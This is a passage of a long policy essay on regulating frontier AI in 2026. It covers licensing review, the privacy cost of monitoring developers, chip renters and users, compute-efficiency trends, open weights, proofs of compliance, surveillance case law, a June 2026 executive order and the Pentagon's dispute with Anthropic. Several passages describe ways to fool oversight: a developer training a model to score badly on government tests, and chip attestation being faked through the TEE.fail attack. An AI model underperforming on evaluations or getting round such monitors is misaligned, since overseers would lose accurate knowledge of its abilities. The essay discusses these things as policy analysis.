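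5. The judge chooses the level of scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny the agency has a strong case, because preventing an epidemic has nothing to do with suppressing ideas, and the company may still publish its source code and offer the model through its own servers with safeguards. Under strict scrutiny it must also show that nothing milder would work, such as retraining the model without data on viruses.
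6. The judge rules by day 90. If the agency has not proved its case, the company gets its licence.

At either level, the refusal would probably survive if the tests were sound and the company could not remove the ability, but it would fail if the real reason were that the model criticised the president. If the agency also ordered the company's scientists not to publish a paper on how they trained the model, it would have to justify that order separately, under the much stricter standard of the Pentagon Papers case.

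The procedure carries a safety risk, because an understaffed agency might miss the deadline for a dangerous model and the law would then have to allow its release. Congress could let a judge grant one short extension for good cause. It could also require the agency to go to court over each refusal, which would be practical because few companies can train models of this size.

Appeals are a harder problem because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, whereas a state that wrongly allows a film can still stop later showings. An agency that lost at trial would therefore need an order keeping the weights private until a higher court ruled. If that took a year, the company would be unable to publish for that year despite having won at trial.

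## Privacy: who must be watched for AI rules to work

An agency can refuse a licence only if it knows that somebody has trained a model, so it has to monitor some group of people or companies. It could watch the few companies that train frontier models, everyone who owns or rents AI chips, or everyone who uses a model. Bostrom's imagined Panopticon would cover the whole population, whether or not they used AI. The loss of privacy rises steeply as the group grows, because more people are watched and the records reveal more about each of them.

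### Developers

A compute threshold works as a monitoring tool because large training runs are hard to hide. An H100, the chip Alexander priced at $40,000, can do about 10^15 operations a second and runs at perhaps 40% of that speed during training. At that rate, 20,000 of them would take about five months to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law. They would also draw roughly 30 megawatts, so a regulator could check a developer's report against its chip purchases and power bills.

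The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and only a handful of companies can afford runs of that size. Their reports would contain trade secrets but little about individuals beyond the names of responsible managers, though incident reports may quote a user's conversation.

Monitoring developers becomes much more personal if governments also restrict research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could keep the option of halting AI development. He thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, and that one way to enforce them would be to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so few interviews would be needed. But an engineer who must explain her ideas to the government loses far more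 privacy than one whose employer reports how many chips it used.

### Chip owners and cloud customers

A developer can rent chips in data centres instead of buying them, so regulators also want to know who rents them. Banks already run "know your customer" checks to detect money laundering. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud companies, which would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so the proposal would have affected Americans too.

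A narrower rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, covers licences to export certain advanced chips. The buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the applicant must list any who are based in, or whose parent company is headquartered in, one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The government went further in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country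 under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100 chips, which would cost some $30 million.

A student who rents eight chips is far below this limit. The rule also applies based on where a company is based, not on anyone's citizenship, so a Chinese engineer at a French firm does not trigger it. Operators have to add up what they supply across linked data centres, so they must keep continuous records of who uses how much, but they do not have to inspect what their customers are computing. But American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a cautious seller has a reason to ask more questions than the rule requires.

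Chip location checks are meant to catch smuggling. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not in the wrong part of the world. The check reveals almost nothing about any person when the chip sits in a warehouse full of others, but in a laptop it would help to track the owner.

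### Users

AI companies can log conversations and scan them for signs of misuse, ask for identity documents, or reserve their most dangerous models for vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2. These measures collect the most sensitive data. A chatbot's logs might show that a woman is pregnant and thinking of leaving her husband, which is more private than a cloud company's record that she rented eight chips in March.

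Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A company with its customers' passports on file could have kept serving Americans, so such rules encourage companies to collect passports.

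Logs that a company keeps for safety can also be used for other purposes. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations its users had deleted, and the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The newspaper wanted evidence of copying, and the users had no part in the dispute. Police, divorce lawyers and foreign governments could also find uses for such logs.

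Scanning would also wrongly flag some innocent users, whose private conversations the company's reviewers would then read.

### How long watching developers is enough

Watching only the largest developers works as long as nobody else can train a dangerous model. But better methods keep reducing the compute required. If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it takes C × 2^(−t/h). For example, if a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement halves every eight months, it will halve six times in four years, to about 1.6 × 10^24.

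The eight-month figure, which Bullock and colleagues repeat, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. A figure of 14.3 months would leave about 10^25 operations after four years, and 4.5 months would leave about 6 × 10^22.

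Newer estimates show faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale and found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho raised his best guess to tenfold, now counting the training that developers do after the main run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The institute, where Barnett works, wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and fast progress strengthens its case for acting soon.

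The last column below shows how long it would be before 760 H100s, the most a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without triggering the November rule, could train the model in 100 days. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Operations needed after four years | Time until 760 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month halving | about 3-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.5 years |
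| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 8 × 10^22 | 2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10^22 | 1.6 years |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 1.5 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^18 | 0.9 to 1.3 years |

At the tenfold rate, a single server with eight H100s could do the training in about five weeks by the end of 2030. Chip performance per dollar is also rising by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If both trends continue, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2,000 by then.

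There are good reasons to doubt that result. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put the date in the last column anywhere from 11 months to more than five years away. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones, so someone with one server might get only a fraction of the benefit. Ho also suspects that much of the improvement comes from better data, some of which developers make with stronger models. A small group would need access to such a model to do the same.

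The estimates also concern a fixed level of capability, while the most advanced models keep improving. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier came mainly from using more compute, but that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. A regulator who watches only the largest developers will still see the newest capabilities first, but will gradually lose track of older ones. This may be acceptable if the main danger is superintelligence, which will probably appear first in a huge data centre. It is much less acceptable if the danger is a model just good enough to guide a novice through making a virus, because such a model remains dangerous as the compute needed to build it falls.

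Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either cover more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start. Regulators could also try to slow algorithmic improvements, but limits on hardware would do little. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimated that developers could have made half of them with only eight H100s. Slowing such improvements would therefore require restrictions on researchers. If developers learned to train a model across many small sites, Barnett suggests that governments could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, which would extend AI monitoring to the general public's internet traffic.

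### Open weights

Most people who want a capable model can download one instead of training it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each leading open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. On its own index, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January.

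The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. In October, Barry of Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models released up to June and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. All these figures understate the distance to the most capable systems, because companies have stronger models they have not released. Even so, a regulator who discovers a dangerous ability in a newly released closed model may have only a few months before anyone can download something similar.

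The company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, notice suspicious patterns, close accounts, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. None of this is possible once the weights are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that running it takes only a few, and the weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To control such a model after its release, a government would have to look for copies and watch very small computers, which in practice means watching users.

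Open weights also protect privacy. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can run these models on their own machines without sending any data to a provider. A clinic can use one to analyse patient records that it could not lawfully send to an AI company. Banning open weights would make it easier to avoid searching people's computers later, but would also push everyone towards services that keep logs. A law that restricts open models for safety should therefore limit what closed services may record.

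### Proving compliance while revealing less

Inspectors can sometimes confirm a fact without seeing the data behind it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe systems that allow an agreed use of information and prevent other uses. Suppose that a regulator wants to know how many people have asked a chatbot for help with making a pathogen. Such a system would need five properties:

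- Input privacy: the regulator's program searches the logs inside a sealed part of a computer, so the regulator never reads the conversations and the company never sees the search terms.
- Output privacy: the regulator receives only a total, with a little random noise added so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in it.
- Input verification: digital signatures show that the logs are genuine.
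- Output verification: the regulator can check that the agreed program produced the total.
- Flow governance: neither side can change the program or the permitted question alone.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that Trask founded, tried part of this with Anthropic and AISI. The trial let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to its owner, but the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. The weak point is flow governance, which covers who decides what questions may be asked. A program that counts requests about pathogens can just as easily count requests about organising a strike, and the mathematics does not protect people from a ministry that alone controls the list of permitted questions.

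A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to show that it trained a model by an agreed procedure, with fewer operations than the legal limit, while keeping its data and weights secret. It would first publish a digital fingerprint that fixes the data and the starting weights, then prove that each training step followed correctly from the one before. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues did this for an image model with 10 million parameters in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Checking the proof took about a tenth of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes for every training step. The largest open-weight models have roughly 100,000 times as many parameters, so the method is far from practical for frontier models.

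A method that takes less computation has the developer save copies of the model during training and let an inspector repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests this on language models, but the inspector has to see the data. Neither method can rule out a second, secret training run. A censor could also use either method to make developers prove that their models had learned only from approved texts.

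To rule out secret runs, a government would need some way to check the chips themselves. The H100 can already produce a signed statement about its own configuration and the software that controls it, which cloud customers use to check that nobody has tampered with their machines. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built optional software to show which country a chip is in. But these features mostly protect an owner who wants them to work. A data-centre owner trying to deceive inspectors would have physical access to the servers, and in October 2025 researchers showed, in an attack called TEE.fail, that someone with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and fake the signed statements.

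According to Barnett, a monitor that can distinguish training from ordinary use without being too invasive is still an ideal. If states did not trust such monitors, he expects they would demand to see everything the chips run, or switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm they are off. Chips that run only approved models would help stop people from running a stolen bioweapons model, but a despot could also use them to block any model that criticised him.

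### What courts require

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. For decades the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank or a telephone company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that doctrine. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of several robberies and, without a warrant, obtained 127 days of location records from his mobile phone companies. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant, because such records give a detailed picture of a person's life and a phone produces them automatically.

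Chatbot logs are at least as revealing as the phone location records in *Carpenter*, which favours requiring a warrant. But users choose what to type, so the government could argue that they share it voluntarily. The stronger comparison may be with letters and emails, whose contents courts protect even though a company carries them. Records of who bought 5,000 chips look much more like the ordinary business records that the *Carpenter* majority said its ruling did not cover. The court also said it was not considering collection for national security, the reason a government would probably give for monitoring AI.

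Companies also have some protection. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court treated only a few industries, such as gun dealing and mining, as so closely regulated that officials may inspect them with fewer safeguards. Congress might try to add AI data centres to that group, but it would be legally safer to let operators challenge a demand for customer records before complying.

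In Europe the main authority on mass monitoring is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021), which arose after Edward Snowden revealed that Britain was intercepting huge volumes of internet traffic. The European Court of Human Rights allowed bulk interception but required safeguards at every stage, from collection to the moment an analyst reads a message. The law must state the grounds for interception and set rules for selecting, sharing, keeping and deleting material. Independent bodies must authorise the operation at the start, supervise it and review it afterwards. Britain's system failed because a minister authorised the warrants, the applications did not specify the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without first getting internal approval.

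A law that gave a security agency access to everyone's AI conversations would have to meet these standards. An independent body would have to approve the categories of danger the software looks for, and any search aimed at a named user would need separate approval. The judges thought the intrusion grew as the process moved from automatic filtering to human reading. That distinction is less reassuring when the filter is a language model that can interpret and summarise every conversation. If the law also made companies keep everyone's logs to fight ordinary crime, it would resemble the directive that the EU's Court of Justice struck down in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

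### Data centres and people

Civil liberties groups have good reason to distrust assurances that monitoring will stay narrow. A customer register for finding illegal training runs also lists who is doing AI research, and police or tax officials will eventually ask to see it. Identity checks exclude people who have no documents or who fear their own government. People who think an official may read their questions ask fewer of them, including questions about their health or legal rights.

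Alexander replies that registering chip factories and data centres is ordinary industrial regulation. This is convincing for the largest sites. An inspector who counts the chips and checks the power supply in a hall of 20,000 H100s learns no more about private life than one who visits a chemical plant. The reply is weaker for data centres that rent computing to the public, because they may also hold a hospital's records. A rule should let inspectors measure how much computing a customer uses, but not see what it is for unless a judge has approved a closer inspection.

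The reply also holds only for a limited time, since the efficiency estimates suggest that a threshold low enough to catch the same capability will cover small businesses within a few years and may later cover individuals. A legislature could set a minimum size in law, such as 1,000 H100s or the equivalent, and forbid the agency to monitor anything smaller without a new vote. Some dangerous capabilities would eventually fall below that line, and the public would then depend on defences such as DNA screening and better software security. People who find that risk unacceptable would have to persuade the legislature to put private individuals under surveillance, because the agency could not lower the threshold a little each year on its own.

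## The rule of law: executive discretion, secret criteria and retaliation

The rule of law is the principle that the law binds officials as well as everybody else. A statutory threshold protects people with small computers only while officials obey it. The statute would offer little protection if an agency monitored people below the threshold, or enforced it against one company and ignored it for another.

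In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained the idea with a story about a king called Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails. Rex first decides each dispute as it arises, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, so his subjects still can't tell what he expects of them. He means well throughout. Scholars have drawn up various lists of what a ruler like Rex should do instead, and four requirements matter most for AI:

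1. Public rules: people can find out in advance what the government forbids and what it may do to them.
2. Reasons: an official who decides against somebody explains the decision under those rules.
3. Equal application: officials treat similar cases alike, whether the people involved praise the government or criticise it.
4. Court review: an independent judge can hear a challenge and reverse the decision.

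These four requirements don't concern how strict the rules are, so a total ban on superintelligence could meet them all and a voluntary testing programme could meet none. In 2026 the American government regulated frontier models mostly without new statutes, and two of the disputes that followed show how much the requirements matter in practice.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, mainly to protect computer systems from AI models that are good at hacking. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

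1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well AI models can attack computers, and decide what result is high enough to cause concern.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
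3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

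Developers take part voluntarily. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials may do under that section and does not affect their powers under other laws. Another clause, standard in executive orders, states that the order gives no one any enforceable rights, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's designation, or a bank that wanted to be a trusted partner, could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

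### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, imposing the export licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to the geopolitical analysts Stratfor. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

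Export controls make it easy for an official to act quickly and without explanation. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule that applies to its competitors. Congress has also exempted these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions in court, though a company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution. These arrangements make some sense for missile parts bound for a foreign army, but they are much harder to defend when the practical effect is to take a product away from a company's American customers.

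OpenAI faced softer pressure. Stratfor reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities the federal government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making such vetting permanent but thought cooperating was the best way to get wider access later.

Officials were vetting OpenAI's customers five weeks before the agencies finished the framework setting the rules for such arrangements, which was due by 1 August and is dated 31 July. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, under an administration that opposes AI regulation.

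Critics with different politics call the result licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the supposedly voluntary order established an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner, who also describes the system as de facto licensing, adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to a developer that wants Britain's AI Security Institute to test a model before release.

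Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, says the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of two models. But Commerce relied on export law against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request, so neither episode legally depended on the order. Together, though, the voluntary system and the government's use of export law resemble licensing, because a developer that refuses the government's invitation has to wonder, even without an explicit threat, whether it will get a letter like Anthropic's.

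This is worse than a real licensing law in one respect, because a company that has "volunteered" has nothing to appeal against. An applicant under a statute can read the criteria, demand a decision by the deadline and appeal against a refusal, at least if Congress includes safeguards like those in *Freedman*.

### The suit for a seven-page document

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked the government in August for the text of the framework, the names of its participants and the legal authority for it. It sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Explaining the nonprofit's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers may use them,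 without oversight from Congress or the public.

The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | national security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged advice |
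| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners, June to September | 46 | national security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

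The government has a reasonable case for keeping secret the names of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool, because a foreign intelligence service could use the list to choose targets. Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. Companies have to know its terms to take part, and a small developer that hopes to compete with them cannot find out what it would have to do. Secrecy about legal authority is the hardest to defend, since knowing which statute an agency relies on does not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The only record the government identified on this point is the draft order from May, which has no legal force.

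### Control through chokepoints

In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath gives a more general account of what is wrong with the order. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use "chokepoint" for a point in a network that others must pass through, such as the bank systems that carry dollar payments. A government that controls the chokepoint can decide who gets through. Heath argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling such points, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules while avoiding ordinary rulemaking and, where possible, the courts.

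On this account, early access to frontier models is a new chokepoint. The NSA can designate a model under a secret procedure, and the government and the developer can then restrict it to a circle of partners for as long as they like. Heath argues that companies would agree to this because they gain from it too. The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions nobody else, so the leading firms can use the state's authority to help write rules that keep out their competitors. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the agencies and seek designation as trusted partners. Heath regards this as how people behave when they recognise a patronage system.

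Heath was writing soon after Trump signed the order and admitted that it might come to nothing. Some of the analysis has held up. Officials did start choosing customers, and the names are secret. The fear of indefinite restriction has not come true so far. Anthropic's models came back within three weeks, and the company now sells a stronger one, Fable 5.2, to the public. But the power to restrict models can affect companies even if officials rarely use it. An executive who knows the government could delay her next model may hesitate to criticise the president, and nobody could prove why she kept quiet.

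### Whether cyber defence requires speed and secrecy

The administration presents the order as a defensive measure. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with the protection of military and civilian government computers, and the order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If a new model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and everyone gets it on the same day, criminals can start looking for the flaws before the hospitals have repaired them. Giving the people who maintain the software early access could prevent serious harm.

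There is also a good case for acting quickly. An ordinary federal rule can take eight months or more to clear the required reviews, and rivals may match a model's abilities sooner than that. Without secrecy, a developer could train a model to score badly on the government's tests, and a criminal could learn from them which attacks the NSA considers feasible.

These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret and giving some defenders early access, but they don't justify keeping the rest of the procedure secret. Medical boards keep their exam questions confidential but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the rules for appeals, without making the exams useless. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests for, the deadline for a decision, the criteria for becoming a trusted partner and the way to challenge a designation. It could do so quickly, since the framework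 is only seven pages long.

Some supporters of regulation see the order as a good start. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it lays the groundwork for a workable system but fails to make that system compulsory. A compulsory system would probably also be more lawful, because Congress would have to pass a statute, which would normally set criteria, require reasons for decisions and provide a right of appeal.

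### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other dispute was about whether the government may punish a company that refuses its terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack targets without a person deciding to. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

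Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in private emails and in public that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also mentioned the opposite course of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

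At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "I think we are very close here".

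The Pentagon has a serious argument about democracy. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* states most clearly that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a vendor able to withhold or limit an essential technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander would be right to worry about a supplier that might object during an operation. Anthropic is unelected, and its view of which surveillance is acceptable has no more legal authority than any other company's.

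But this is only an argument for buying from another supplier. Nobody in the litigation disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had offered several times to help it switch. The case is about the further measures, which Anthropic estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon used two statutes that give the risk similar names but are worded differently. A company has to challenge the use of each statute in a different court, and Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

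| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | sabotage, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Notice to the company | the statute has no procedure for it | before the decision, unless urgent national security interests require delay |
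| Measures under review | the president's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation | exclusion from the department's supply chain |
| Result | unlawful, 27 August | lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence came from the government's own documents. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to show that it would have taken the same steps without the public criticism, and Lin ruled that it had not shown this. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised its work. Officials were also negotiating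 with the company and later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work, both of which are hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

She also found a violation of due process, because Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted. A hearing would have been useful because the main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. But the company showed with uncontradicted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The department also broke its own procedures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. Hegseth was supposed to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The government conceded that no statute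 allowed him to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague rejected Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion under the newer statute. They gave weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. On free speech, they held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports regulation. On due process, they found that the department had promptly told the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair opportunity to object.

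### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. One refers to "an adversary", which is a difficult label to apply to an American company with a security clearance because it insisted on two contract clauses. The other refers to "any person", which includes such a company. The measures differed too. Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a boycott by every defence contractor, while the D.C. Circuit was considering whether one department could keep a product out of its own systems. A judge could strike down the boycott and uphold the exclusion without contradiction.

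However, the two courts cannot both be right about the facts. Lin traced the refused tasks to a 2025 incident, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that he had no objection to the overseas operation. On her account, officials brought up old, minor difficulties to justify a punishment. The D.C. Circuit treated similar incidents as ample support for a judgement about security. The courts also disagree about motive, on which the free speech claim depends.

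Part of the explanation may be how far each court trusted the executive in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's access to AI during an active conflict. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but wanted some evidence before deferring. Her caution seems well founded. At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

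Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The argument for a narrow reading is that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts such as sabotage, and a company that openly negotiates a restriction does nothing similar. The majority's reading is awkward for AI safety because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and laws may soon require them to. If built-in refusals can make a supplier a security risk, one law might require a safeguard that another treats as a reason to exclude the supplier. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what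 counts as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government has also appealed against an earlier order by Lin, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

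Court review protected Anthropic to some extent, since Lin blocked the measures 17 days after the company sued. By then more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had moved a government project to a competitor's model. A smaller firm might not have survived long enough to win, or might have accepted the Pentagon's terms to avoid the fight.

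### Making the government prove its case

A statute could instead require the government to persuade a judge before it stops a model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is almost the reverse of what happened in June, when a letter was enough to stop a model and Anthropic had to persuade the department to relent. The company benefits from a heavy burden of proof on the government, but its concern about arbitrary treatment is understandable given its experience this year.

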